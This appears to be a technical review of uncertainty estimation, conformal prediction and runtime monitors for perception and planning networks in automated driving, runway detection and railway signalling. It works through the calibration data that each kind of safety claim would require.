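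Clouds have a comparable effect on images taken from above. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that classify satellite images. Under heavy simulated cloud, one model had a calibration error of 40.0%, and temperature scaling fitted on clear images left it at 40.3%. Ensembles helped somewhat, and a Gaussian-process output roughly halved the overconfidence. Satellite images differ a good deal from a landing camera's view, but in both cases temperature scaling fitted on clear images would fail because those images contain no information about how far to lower the confidence under cloud.

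### Models that predict and drive

A trajectory predictor estimates where other road users will go. According to the survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), some predictors describe the future path with a normal distribution and others with a mixture of several. The network that Manas and colleagues modified instead gives a probability to each of 415 fixed paths. They tested it in Boston after training it either there or in Singapore, where people drive on the left. After training in Boston, the network ranked the path the vehicle actually took 12th on average and typically gave it a probability of 4.1%. After training in Singapore, the average rank was between 17th and 18th and the typical probability was 2.9%. They didn't report calibration error across cities, so the results show worse predictions but not whether the network became overconfident.

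Another survey, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), concludes that current predictors often overestimate uncertainty in familiar scenes and underestimate it in new ones. These errors affect the planner, which chooses the car's own path. In tests on pedestrian scenes, *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) found that planning succeeded more often when predictions were well calibrated, but not necessarily when their average position error was smaller.

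Video world models, which generate possible continuations of a camera recording, also tend to produce too narrow a range of futures. In *DriveOddsBench*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had eleven of them generate 16 futures for each of 200 recorded driving situations, then measured quantities such as the gap to the vehicle ahead. If a model's probabilities were right, the real value would be equally likely to take any of the 17 places when ranked with the 16 generated values, so it would fall outside their range in 2 of 17 cases, or 11.8%. The real value fell outside that range in 28% to 61% of cases, depending on the model. In one case, picked to illustrate the problem, the vehicle ahead braked but none of the 16 futures contained any braking, so a planner that relied on them would have had no reason to slow down.

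End-to-end driving networks go directly from sensor data to a planned path. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists their possible uncertainty outputs, including sets of sampled plans, ensemble disagreement and calibrated risk scores, and warns that these can be poorly calibrated when conditions differ from the training data. A network's own errors can also create unfamiliar conditions. If the car drifts half a metre from the lane centre, the camera's view may differ from anything in recordings of good human driving, and the next error may be larger. *SUPER-AD* (2025) includes cases in which a planner steered towards ground where the car could not drive, because its internal map had marked that ground, with high confidence, as drivable.

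None of these outputs is necessarily the probability of a bad manoeuvre. Some planners calculate a collision probability, but according to *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026), nobody had systematically compared these probabilities with actual collision rates while the planner was in control.

Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues came close to such a comparison in simulation in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026). They used dropout to measure a driving network's uncertainty in 113,000 episodes and counted collisions, departures from the road and failures to reach the goal. The failure rate was 1.0% in the least uncertain tenth of episodes and 15.0% in the most uncertain tenth. The curve they fitted to convert uncertainty into a failure probability had a calibration error of 1.4 percentage points.

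The ranking is useful, but a calibration error of 1.4 points is large when the three failure rates add up to only about 3.6%. Even among the episodes with the lowest uncertainty, one in a hundred failed. Marvi and colleagues tested the network's driving on two other data sets, but they measured calibration only on the kind of data they had trained on.

Vision-language-action models take images and text instructions and output actions. Many choose each action as a series of tokens, or discrete codes, and the average probability of the chosen tokens can serve as confidence. Zollo and Zemel tested this measure on simulated robot arms. In most of their tests, calibration improved until about halfway through the task and then leveled off or worsened. Token probabilities describe the next action rather than the outcome, so a robot that has already knocked over a bottle may still assign high probability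 to its next movement. A car that has entered the wrong lane could likewise assign high probability to its next steering command. Models that generate actions from random noise instead of tokens, such as the one Keller and colleagues studied, have no built-in estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

In most of the available tests for driving, models answer questions about images. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, added glare, fog, blur and lens dirt to road scenes. On one set of questions, glare reduced the accuracy of the general-purpose model Qwen3.5 from 42% to 30% and raised its calibration error from 50% to 63%. For DriveFusionQA, a model trained for driving, the calibration error fell slightly under glare, from 24% to 22%. But the chance that a wrong answer had a higher uncertainty score than a right one also fell,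 from 62% to 55%, where 50% is no better than guessing. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 scored 57% on this measure for clear images from French driving-theory tests. It can also plan paths, but the experiment did not examine them.

### Safety evidence or a development tool

Researchers disagree about how far a safety case can rely on these estimates. Willers and colleagues at Bosch call reliable confidence information "a vital enabler of a safety argument", because a car that measures its own uncertainty can rely more on another sensor or hand over to the driver. Sicking and colleagues, from Fraunhofer and Volkswagen, want developers to base requirements for the uncertainty estimate on its intended use and then test it, especially where conditions change from familiar to unfamiliar. They expect regulators to accept such tests as evidence.

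The strongest recent evidence against relying on an ensemble comes from robotics. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three networks to predict how a simulated block moves when a robot pushes it, then made the floor slippery. Prediction error rose to 2.8 times its normal value, but the networks' disagreement fell by about a quarter. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which did not affect the block's motion, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

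The three networks had the same weakness because none used the block's response to earlier pushes. Khan and Šiljak therefore doubt that a more varied ensemble would help. Black ice could expose the same weakness in a car, because it looks much like wet asphalt. Hidden road users are another difficult case. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) points out that the members of an ensemble trained to predict what the sensors will record may agree perfectly while a vehicle is hidden from view.

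Khan and Šiljak suggest comparing predictions with what the camera then records. This comparison did reveal the slippery floor, but it can be made only after the robot has acted, and by then a car on ice may already be sliding.

Finding weak spots during development is much less demanding. In Marvi and colleagues' experiment, engineers who reviewed the most uncertain tenth of episodes would find about four times as many failures per episode as in a random sample. They would still miss more than half of all failures, but they could use the ones they found to improve the network. Marvi and colleagues automated this search by rewarding half of the simulated vehicles for making their neighbours more uncertain. After the driving network trained against these vehicles, its success rate on unfamiliar data from Argoverse 2 rose from 78% to 82%. EASA's guidance also treats epistemic uncertainty mainly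 as a matter for development.

A safety claim depends on how often the detector fails without the uncertainty estimate flagging it, and that rate has to be measured in the conditions the claim covers. If the detector finds the pedestrian in all of 3,000 independent encounters in fog to which the estimator gave low uncertainty, the maker can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate for such encounters is below one in 1,000. The claim doesn't extend to a dust storm, even if the estimator gives low uncertainty there too.

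## Conformal prediction and other statistical guarantees

Conformal prediction turns the output of any model into a set of possible answers that leaves out the truth at most a chosen fraction of the time. This guarantee is a theorem that holds whether or not the model is well calibrated. But it holds only on average, and at the error rates a strict safety budget allows, the method needs about as much data as testing the model directly.

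### The algorithm

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction:

1. Take a trained network and $n$ labelled cases that it has not trained on.
2. Give each case a score that is high when the network is badly wrong.
3. Choose the permitted miss rate $\alpha$, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold $\hat{q}$.
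4. For a new case, output every answer whose score would be at most $\hat{q}$.

For the runway camera, the score could be the sideways error in metres. With 999 test landings and $\alpha = 0.1$, the rank is 900. If the 900th smallest error is 1.8 metres, the system reports its calculated position plus or minus 1.8 metres. For a classifier, the score can be one minus the softmax probability of the true class. If $\hat{q}$ is 0.85, the output contains every class with a probability of at least 15%. An image patch with 70% for "pedestrian", 20% for "cyclist" and 10% for "car" then gets the set {pedestrian, cyclist}.

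Errors are larger in haze, so an interval of the same width for every landing is crude. If the network also estimates a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each landing, the engineer can divide each error by its $\sigma$ before sorting. The interval is then $\pm\hat{q}\sigma$. The protection level in satellite navigation has the same form, but its multiplier comes from a normal distribution instead of observed errors.

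### Why the guarantee holds

If the scores have no ties, the probability that the output contains the truth satisfies

$$1 - \alpha \;\leq\; P(\text{truth in set}) \;\leq\; 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every order of the $n$ calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent cases from the same conditions satisfy it. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to $n+1$, so it is no higher than the $k$-th smallest calibration score with probability $k/(n+1)$. In the runway example, $k$ is 900 and the probability is 900/1,000, or 90%.

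This argument does not depend on how good the network is. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, point out that the lower limit holds even for an extremely poor model and a small calibration set, but a poor model produces large sets. If the runway network guessed at random, the interval might be plus or minus 200 metres, which would contain the true value 90% of the time but be too wide to be useful for landing.

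### A budget of one miss in 100,000

In the earlier pedestrian detector example, only two of the 36,000 images in an average hour belonged to a critical encounter. A system that always output "clear" would be wrong in about 0.006% of images, so it would satisfy $\alpha = 0.01\%$ while missing every pedestrian. Calibrating on each class separately, here using only encounters with a pedestrian, avoids this problem. For each encounter, the engineer records the detector's highest confidence in the pedestrian while there was still time to brake. The score is one minus that confidence, and the car brakes whenever the confidence reaches $1 - \hat{q}$. With this calibration, $\alpha$ limits the miss rate per encounter, so it can be set equal to the error budget of $10^{-5}$.

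If $\alpha$ is smaller than $1/(n+1)$, the required rank is higher than the number of scores. The threshold is then infinite and the output contains every possible answer, which for this car would mean braking all the time. A budget of $10^{-5}$ therefore requires at least 99,999 calibration encounters, or about a million hours of driving at one encounter every ten hours. With exactly 99,999, the braking threshold is the lowest confidence in the set, so it falls to zero if the network proposed no box for even one pedestrian.

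Even then, the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. For one particular set, the probability of containing the truth follows a beta distribution with parameters $n + 1 - l$ and $l$, where $l$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) relates this result to classical tolerance regions, for which statisticians had the same distribution by 1947. With 99,999 encounters, $l$ is 1 and the formula becomes simple:

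$$P(\text{true miss rate} > m) = (1-m)^{99{,}999}$$

This gives 37% for $m = 10^{-5}$ and 5% for $m = 3 \times 10^{-5}$. If 1,000 carmakers each calibrated a detector this way, the detectors' average miss rate would be within the budget, but about 370 detectors would exceed it, including about 50 that would exceed it by more than a factor of three. A carmaker that wants 95% confidence in its own detector needs about 300,000 encounters and must again use the lowest confidence score as the threshold. A direct test without errors needs the same number of encounters, so conformal prediction saves no data here.

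*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem for neural networks that replace slow engineering simulations, such as those of the stress on each part of an aircraft, where some parts have little data. With 99 calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, there is a 6% chance that the true miss rate is above 15%. The paper proposes a guarantee that applies to the single predictor an engineer will use and matches the standard guarantee when data are plentiful.

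### Limiting an expected loss

A miss isn't always all or nothing. A detector may find four of the five pedestrians in an image. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to any bounded loss that can only fall as the system becomes more cautious, such as the share of objects it misses. Let $\lambda$ be the level of caution, $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ the average loss on the calibration cases and $B$ the largest possible loss. The engineer picks the least cautious $\lambda$ for which

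$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \leq \alpha$$

and the expected loss on a new case is then at most $\alpha$. The term $B/(n+1)$ allows for the possibility that the new case turns out as badly as it can. With 1,000 cases, $B = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the measured loss has to be at most 0.0991. With $\alpha = 10^{-5}$, the extra term alone uses up the whole limit unless there are at least 99,999 cases, and with exactly that many the detector may not miss a single object.

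Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on medical images of gut polyps, setting a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, as the theorem predicts. The standard deviation was 1.1 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded the limit.

The choice of loss matters a great deal for safety. If the loss is the share of pedestrians missed in each image, missing one of ten at a crossing counts as 0.1, while missing the only pedestrian on a road counts as 1, although either miss could be fatal. Images without pedestrians usually count as 0, so if nine images in ten have none, a detector that misses every pedestrian has an average loss of 0.1.

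The theorem also fails for losses that can rise as the system becomes more cautious. A loss that combines missed pedestrians and phantom braking can do this, since a lower braking threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum. They restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. But if the most cautious setting brakes in every image, every other setting is assigned a loss at least as high as that setting's, and there may be no setting that meets the risk limit.

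Two papers from 2026 look for better solutions. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* splits the proof into two steps. First, if the loss never rises as caution increases, the choice of $\lambda$ is stable, which roughly means that leaving out one calibration case makes little difference. Second, stability limits the expected loss. An engineer who could show stability in some other way would not need the condition on the loss. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* compares the worst-case remedy with applying the same idea to the average loss. The average-loss version gives a lower curve, but it uses $\alpha$ directly, without correcting for the limited number of cases.

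### Averages, video and changing conditions

A runway system that is right on every daytime landing and wrong on every night landing satisfies $\alpha = 0.1$ if one landing in ten is at night. Angelopoulos and Bates note that, in general, no method can guarantee the miss rate for every individual input. An engineer can guarantee it for predefined groups by calibrating each one separately, but calibrating eight groups at $\alpha = 10^{-5}$ would take about 800,000 encounters.

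Video breaks exchangeability because neighbouring images are nearly identical. At 20 images per encounter, 99,999 calibration images might show only 5,000 pedestrians. Images from one encounter resemble each other more closely than they resemble an image of a new pedestrian in a new street, so the new image's score is not equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. A random split into calibration and test images hides the problem because almost every test image has a near-copy in the calibration set. Using one score per encounter avoids this but leaves only about 5,000 scores.

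If conditions change in a known way, the engineer can weight the calibration cases. Suppose 10% of them come from night driving, but in winter half of all encounters happen at night. Each night case gets a weight of 5 and each daytime case 0.56. The guarantee then holds for the winter mix, provided that only the mix has changed and the detector performs as before by day and by night. Weighting reduces the effective sample size, so 1,000 cases are worth about 360 equally weighted ones. For a new encounter at night, a finite threshold at $\alpha = 10^{-5}$ would require around 500,000 calibration encounters instead of 99,999. If the calibration set contains no fog, weighting cannot correct for its absence.

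For conditions that drift in unknown ways, Angelopoulos and Bates describe a method that gives recent cases more weight. With normalised weights $\tilde{w}_i$, it guarantees

$$P(\text{truth in set}) \geq 1 - \alpha - 2\sum_i \tilde{w}_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the distance between the conditions of case $i$ and the present ones, measured as the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If every $\epsilon_i$ is 0.01, the limit on the miss rate rises from $10^{-5}$ to about 2%. The true rate may be far lower, but the theorem no longer rules out 2%. One suggested scheme multiplies the weight by 0.99 for each step into the past. The weights then add up to at most 99, however long the record is, so the smallest usable $\alpha$ is 1%. Such methods are much better suited to weather forecasting, where a miss rate of a few percent is tolerable, than to a braking system.

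### Uncertainty wrappers

Conformal prediction adjusts the output to meet a fixed miss rate, whereas the uncertainty wrapper described earlier, which Kläs and colleagues developed at Fraunhofer IESE, leaves the output unchanged and puts an upper bound on its error probability in each group, or leaf, of the decision tree. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, specify that the data for these bounds must be representative of real use and separate from the data used to build the tree. Another part of the wrapper checks whether the car is within its intended area of use, for example by GPS.

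One standard way to calculate the bound $u$ for a leaf with $k$ errors in $n$ cases, at a confidence level $\gamma$, is to solve

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} u^j (1-u)^{n-j} = 1 - \gamma$$

The bound is the highest error rate at which $k$ or fewer errors would still be plausible at the chosen confidence level. For example, a leaf for pedestrians within 10 metres, in daylight and on a dry road, might have 100 errors in 50,000 cases. The observed error rate is then 0.20%, and the wrapper's bound at 99.99% confidence is about 0.29%. With no errors, the bound would be 0.018%, which is still 18 times $10^{-5}$. Reaching $10^{-5}$ at the same confidence level would take about 920,000 error-free cases in this leaf alone.

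Gerber and colleagues used that confidence level in a test with simulated pedestrians in a German town, with weather drawn from ten years of observations. They calibrated the wrapper on 402,040 cases. Even if all of these had fallen into one leaf without an error, the bound would have been $2.3 \times 10^{-5}$. Their figures imply that the detector, which they had deliberately not tuned, was wrong in at least 28% of cases. The cases came from sequences of images, and no sequence was used for both calibration and evaluation. But if the bound counts every image in a sequence as independent, it is too low.

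A decision tree has sharp boundaries, so the reported uncertainty may jump when a pedestrian's distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives. The best of them, a random forest that averages many trees, improved the Brier score slightly, from 0.122 to 0.119. But its reliability term, which measures miscalibration, rose from 0.0007 to 0.113, and much of that was overconfidence. The plain tree seems clearly better for a safety argument because its bound refers to a counted group of cases, which is no longer true once the software averages over many trees.

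*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) found that an uncertainty wrapper gave the most reliable error probabilities for single answers, which conformal prediction was not designed to do. For sets of answers, a combination of the two methods adapted best to easy and hard cases.

### Runways and railway signals

A detector crops a landing camera's image to a box around the runway. If the box cuts off a corner of the runway, the next network cannot find that corner. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) tested two small detectors from the YOLO family on real and synthetic landing images. Both scored above 96% by the usual measure of overlap. When a box also had to contain the whole runway, they scored about 1%, because nearly every box cut off a little of it.

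Conformal prediction added a margin to each side of the box, with $\alpha = 0.3$ for the whole box and a quarter of that for each side. The boxes became 11% to 16% larger in each direction on average, and 74% to 77% of them contained the whole runway. The stricter score rose to between 53% and 57%. This improvement took only a small change in the boxes and no retraining, but about one box in four still cut off part of the runway.

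Calibrating on all 2,315 test images would have allowed an $\alpha$ of about 0.17% at best, because dividing $\alpha$ among four sides quadruples the smallest possible value. Zouzou and colleagues also acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the calibration images matching the conditions in use.

Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, earlier tried $\alpha = 0.1$ on signals along French railway lines. They took 3,414 images from 41 videos filmed from the driver's position, spacing the images at least five seconds apart so that the same signal would not keep reappearing. They could either divide $\alpha$ among the four sides of a box or use the largest of the four errors as a single score, and the single score generally gave smaller boxes.

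Their results depended heavily on what the guarantee covered. When it covered only signals the detector had found, a YOLO detector that they had trained further on railway images looked best, because its boxes had to grow only about a third wider and higher. But it reported few signals. When the guarantee required that, in 90% of images, the boxes together completely cover at least three quarters of all signals, the same detector's boxes had to grow to between 23 and 26 times their original width and height. Andéol and colleagues call boxes from this method unusable in practice. When the guarantee limited the average share of signal area missed to 10%, the best detector's boxes grew by less than 60%.

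No margin could bring two of the detectors, used without further training, within these per-image limits, because they detected nothing in too many images and a margin can only enlarge an existing box. A pedestrian detector with an error budget of $10^{-5}$ would have the same problem if it failed to propose a box in more than one encounter in 100,000.

### Planning around pedestrians

A planner could use the same method to decide how much room to leave for a pedestrian. Suppose a network predicts where people will be over the next three seconds, and an engineer scores each of 999 recorded pedestrians by the largest distance between their predicted and actual positions. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 950th smallest of these distances. If it is 1.2 metres, a car that stays more than 1.2 metres from the predicted path at every moment avoids at least 95% of such pedestrians on average.

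A margin that fails for one pedestrian in 20 fails far too often, but a stricter $\alpha$ soon makes the margin impractically wide. At $10^{-5}$ with 99,999 recordings, the margin would equal the largest recorded error, which could be nine metres if one person turned round and ran for a bus. A car that kept nine metres from everyone could hardly drive down a city street. The car can also change how pedestrians behave. If the recordings show pedestrians near human drivers, and people step out more readily in front of an automated car that always yields, the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the recorded ones.

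### The α in use and the α a budget needs

The table compares the error rates in these experiments with limits from earlier sections. It also gives the smallest calibration set that conformal prediction needs to produce a useful output at each rate.

| Error | Permitted rate | Smallest calibration set |
|---|---|---|
| Runway box cuts off part of the runway | 0.3 per image | 13 |
| Boxes miss too many railway signals | 0.1 per image | 9 |
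| Taxiing system misses a "No Entry" sign | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per taxi operation | 4,999 |
| Detector misses a pedestrian | $10^{-5}$ per encounter | 99,999 |
| Satellite position error beyond the alert limit without warning | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per approach | 4,999,999 |

The last column, which shows how much independent data each claim would take, is a fairer comparison than the ratio between 0.3 and $2 \times 10^{-7}$. That ratio doesn't measure how unsafe the runway detector is, because the experiments count errors per image and a bad bounding box in one image doesn't necessarily endanger a landing.

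Splitting the budget between two sensors would not avoid the need for so many encounters. With 999 encounters each, a camera and a radar could both have a guaranteed average miss rate of one in 1,000, but both guarantees would still hold if the sensors always missed the same people. The joint miss rate could then be one in 1,000, which is 100 times the budget. The maker could instead calibrate the pair as a single detector, but that would again require 99,999 encounters.

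## Runtime monitors that act on low confidence

Any statistical method needs a great deal of data to show that a detector misses only one pedestrian in 100,000. A carmaker might instead accept a detector that makes more errors and add a runtime monitor, which checks the detector's outputs while the car is driving and rejects the doubtful ones. Whether this makes the car safer depends on how many errors the monitor catches, how many correct outputs it rejects, and what the car does after a rejection.

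### Uncertainty as a fault detector

Engineers already use this approach for hardware. If they can't make a memory chip reliable enough, they add a check that detects corrupted values and a response that keeps them from doing harm. The chip fails as often as before, but fewer of its failures cause harm. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that such a check detects.

The proposal by Aravantinos and Schlicht to use a network's uncertainty as such a check has four steps:

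1. List the faults that matter for the vehicle's safety. "Missed object" is too coarse, because a missed pedestrian and a missed bicycle may have different consequences. Small and large errors in an object's heading may also need separate entries.
2. For each fault, choose a threshold and treat the output as faulty if its uncertainty is higher.
3. Run the network on labelled test data and count how many faults the threshold caught and how many it missed.
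4. Decide whether this coverage is high enough for the required integrity level, and design the reaction.

Because only the threshold matters, nobody has to show that the uncertainty is a realistic probability. That would be hard to show. If two networks recognise the same pedestrian in a lidar scan, but one outputs 10% uncertainty and the other 30%, repeating the experiment will not reveal which is right, because each network produces the same output every time.

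If the detector fails in a share $e$ of encounters and the monitor has coverage $c$, the rate of undetected failures is

$$e\,(1-c) = 10^{-3} \times (1 - 0.99) = 10^{-5}$$

With 99% coverage, a detector that fails in one encounter in 1,000 would meet the earlier budget of one in 100,000, provided that the car handles every detected failure safely.

Using a monitor does not reduce the amount of testing needed, however. To show 99% coverage at a 95% confidence level, the monitor has to catch about 300 independent errors without missing one. A detector that fails once in 1,000 encounters needs about 300,000 encounters to produce that many errors, as many as a direct test of the $10^{-5}$ limit would take.

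Engineers could collect errors faster by staging difficult scenes or corrupting images, but they would then know the coverage only for those kinds of error. This is less of a problem for a chip, because engineers know most of the ways it can fail and can trigger them on purpose. An annex to ISO 26262's hardware part lists suitable checks. Aravantinos and Schlicht do not expect a standard list of faults for neural networks any time soon, because the industry has not decided what it will use the networks for.

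Coverage measured on known faults can therefore be much higher than real coverage. Suppose the monitor catches 99% of the kinds of error in the test set, but half of all errors on the road are of other kinds, and it catches only 50% of those. Its real coverage is 74.5%, and the detector and monitor together miss about 25 times as many pedestrians as the budget allows. A monitor that looks only at the uncertainty of each detected box would do worse, since some missed pedestrians have no box.

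### The cost in rejected outputs

A monitor that rejects everything has perfect coverage, so engineers also need to measure how much useful output remains. Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, call an output certain if its confidence is above a threshold and define two rates:

$$\text{remaining error rate} = \frac{\text{certain and wrong}}{\text{all outputs}}, \qquad \text{remaining accuracy rate} = \frac{\text{certain and right}}{\text{all outputs}}$$

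Suppose a detector is wrong in 1,000 of a million encounters. A monitor catches 990 of these errors but also rejects 50,000 correct outputs, about 50 for every error it catches. The system then accepts a wrong output in $10^{-5}$ of all encounters and a correct one in 94.9%.

The monitor rejects more good outputs if it checks every image, including the great majority in which nobody is near the car's path. At ten images a second, rejecting 5% of good outputs means about 1,800 rejections an hour. The car could wait for several rejections in a row before reacting, but it would react later to real errors.

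Henne and colleagues compared five ways of obtaining the confidence score on small images of handwritten digits, everyday objects and German traffic signs. Ensembles did best on all three. On the digits, an ensemble could reduce the remaining error rate from 0.3% to below 0.1% while discarding few correct answers.

Another method that did well was learned confidence, in which the network has an extra output $c$ between 0 and 1 for its own confidence. During training, the network can lower $c$ to get a hint. If it gives the true class a probability of $p$, the training procedure scores it as though it had given $cp + (1-c)$, but adds a penalty proportional to $-\ln c$. With $p = 0.2$ and $c = 0.5$, the adjusted probability is 0.6, which lowers the ordinary logarithmic penalty from 1.61 to 0.51. If the two penalties have equal weight, the hint adds 0.69, so the total is still lower, at 1.20.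 With $p = 0.95$, the same hint would raise the total. The network thus learns to report low confidence where it would otherwise do badly.

The trade-off was less favourable on harder images. Fraunhofer's *How to teach AI to question itself*, an article about these tests, notes that significantly reducing the error rate sometimes came with very high performance losses. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) report in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* that some methods kept the remaining accuracy rate above 80% on the traffic signs with a remaining error rate below 0.1%. A car might therefore lose almost a fifth of its sign readings to get errors below one in 1,000. Bloomfield and colleagues consider such requirements feasible in principle but say the results would need significant improvement.

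Bloomfield and colleagues also explain why a safety requirement should not specify a confidence threshold. Learned confidence usually gave lower scores than the ensemble but separated right answers from wrong ones about as well, so a threshold of 0.7 for learned confidence was roughly equivalent to 0.9 for the ensemble. They conclude that requirements should limit the two remaining rates, and that developers must find a suitable threshold each time they train the network.

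A rule such as "brake only above 90% confidence" could therefore become unsafe after a software update, even if the new network is more accurate. Developers can reset the threshold by replaying old recordings through the new network, provided it was not trained on them. The network will make unusually few errors on recordings from its training data, so they would be a poor measure of how well the monitor catches errors on the road.

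### Checking the runway's corners against each other

A monitor does not have to take the network's uncertainty at face value. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, check whether a landing camera's outputs fit together, by adapting a method that satellite receivers use to detect a faulty satellite signal. The check has four steps:

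1. For each of the runway's four corners, the network predicts a position in the image and a standard deviation for the horizontal and vertical error. It assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution.
2. The software knows the runway's real dimensions. It searches for the aircraft position and orientation (the pose) that would put the corners as close as possible to their predicted places, giving less weight to uncertain corners.
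3. It calculates where the corners should appear from that pose. The differences from the predicted places are the residuals.
4. It divides each residual by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. If the sum is too large, it rejects the image.

For horizontal residuals $r_{x,k}$ and vertical residuals $r_{y,k}$, the sum is

$$T = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \left( \frac{r_{x,k}^2}{\sigma_{x,k}^2} + \frac{r_{y,k}^2}{\sigma_{y,k}^2} \right)$$

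Four corners give eight measurements. The pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation, which leaves two degrees of freedom. If the predicted errors are realistic, $T$ follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, for which

$$P(T > t) = e^{-t/2}$$

A threshold of 13.8 would then reject one good image in 1,000.

The algorithm printed in the paper reverses the decision rule. It rejects an image if the probability density at $T$ is *above* a threshold, which would reject the images where the corners fit best. The paper's explanation gives the statistically correct rule, which is that a large $T$ triggers the alarm.

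Valentin and colleagues used LARD, a public set of runway images, with 10,093 images for training and 1,261 for validation. They cropped every image around the runway, so the test did not include finding it. The network they used for the monitoring tests located the runway's corners with an average error of 0.8 pixels, and all their networks processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop.

The predicted errors were close to calibrated but slightly too small. Valentin and colleagues suggest that a safety-critical system might widen each standard deviation by about 20%. The underestimate affects the alarm rate because $T$ depends on the square of the standard deviation. If all the standard deviations were too small by a factor of 1.2, the threshold of 13.8 would reject about eight good images in 1,000 instead of one.

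Widening the standard deviations too far makes the test less sensitive. If they are 20% too large, $T$ falls by about 31%, so a fault that should produce a $T$ of 18 produces 12.5 and passes. This differs from satellite navigation, where inflating the errors makes a protection level more cautious. The paper remarks that slight underconfidence is safer because it keeps the test sensitive, though with more false alarms, but this contradicts both the formula and the paper's own account a few lines earlier.

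To test the monitor, Valentin and colleagues took a real mistake, in which the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close, and simulated it for all the validation images. The resulting values of $T$ were clearly separate from those for normal predictions, because no pose could fit two correct corners and two that were so far out. This shows that the check works for one large fault, but an error of 20 metres would leave much smaller residuals and be harder to tell from ordinary noise.

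The check fails when the corner errors are correlated. If glare shifts all four corners sideways by the same amount, a slightly different pose fits them almost perfectly, and $T$ stays small. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that perfectly correlated errors would be undetectable. The problem could be common, because six of the eight independent ways the corners can move look just like a change of pose, and only the other two leave a residual. Using more points, such as runway markings, would reveal more errors, provided the same glare did not move those points too.

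### Three monitors on one runway detector

Other monitors look for trouble before the network has produced an output. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, combined three kinds on a small network that finds the runway in an image:

- A monitor for operating conditions compares the aircraft's position and orientation with the limits of a normal approach. In service, these data would come from satellite navigation and motion sensors.
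- A monitor for unfamiliar inputs measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
- A monitor for model errors reads values from the network's last internal layer. It rejects the output if they fall outside the ranges that it recorded for correct detections in training.

The monitors were tested on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not trained on. Safety gain is the share of all images that the network got wrong and the monitor rejected. Residual hazard, which equals the remaining error rate, is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor accepted. Availability cost is the share that the network got right but the monitor rejected.

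| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model errors | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The three monitors together caught 48% of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all the images, and rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. On its own, the monitor for model errors did much better than chance, catching about 20% of the errors while rejecting 11% of the images.

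The comparison with chance is a little unfair to the monitor for operating conditions, which is meant to keep the system within the limits for which the maker has evidence, even if the network would have detected the runway anyway. Dario and colleagues also defined errors strictly, counting any box that overlapped the true one by less than 70%. Still, they conclude that the monitors reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems.

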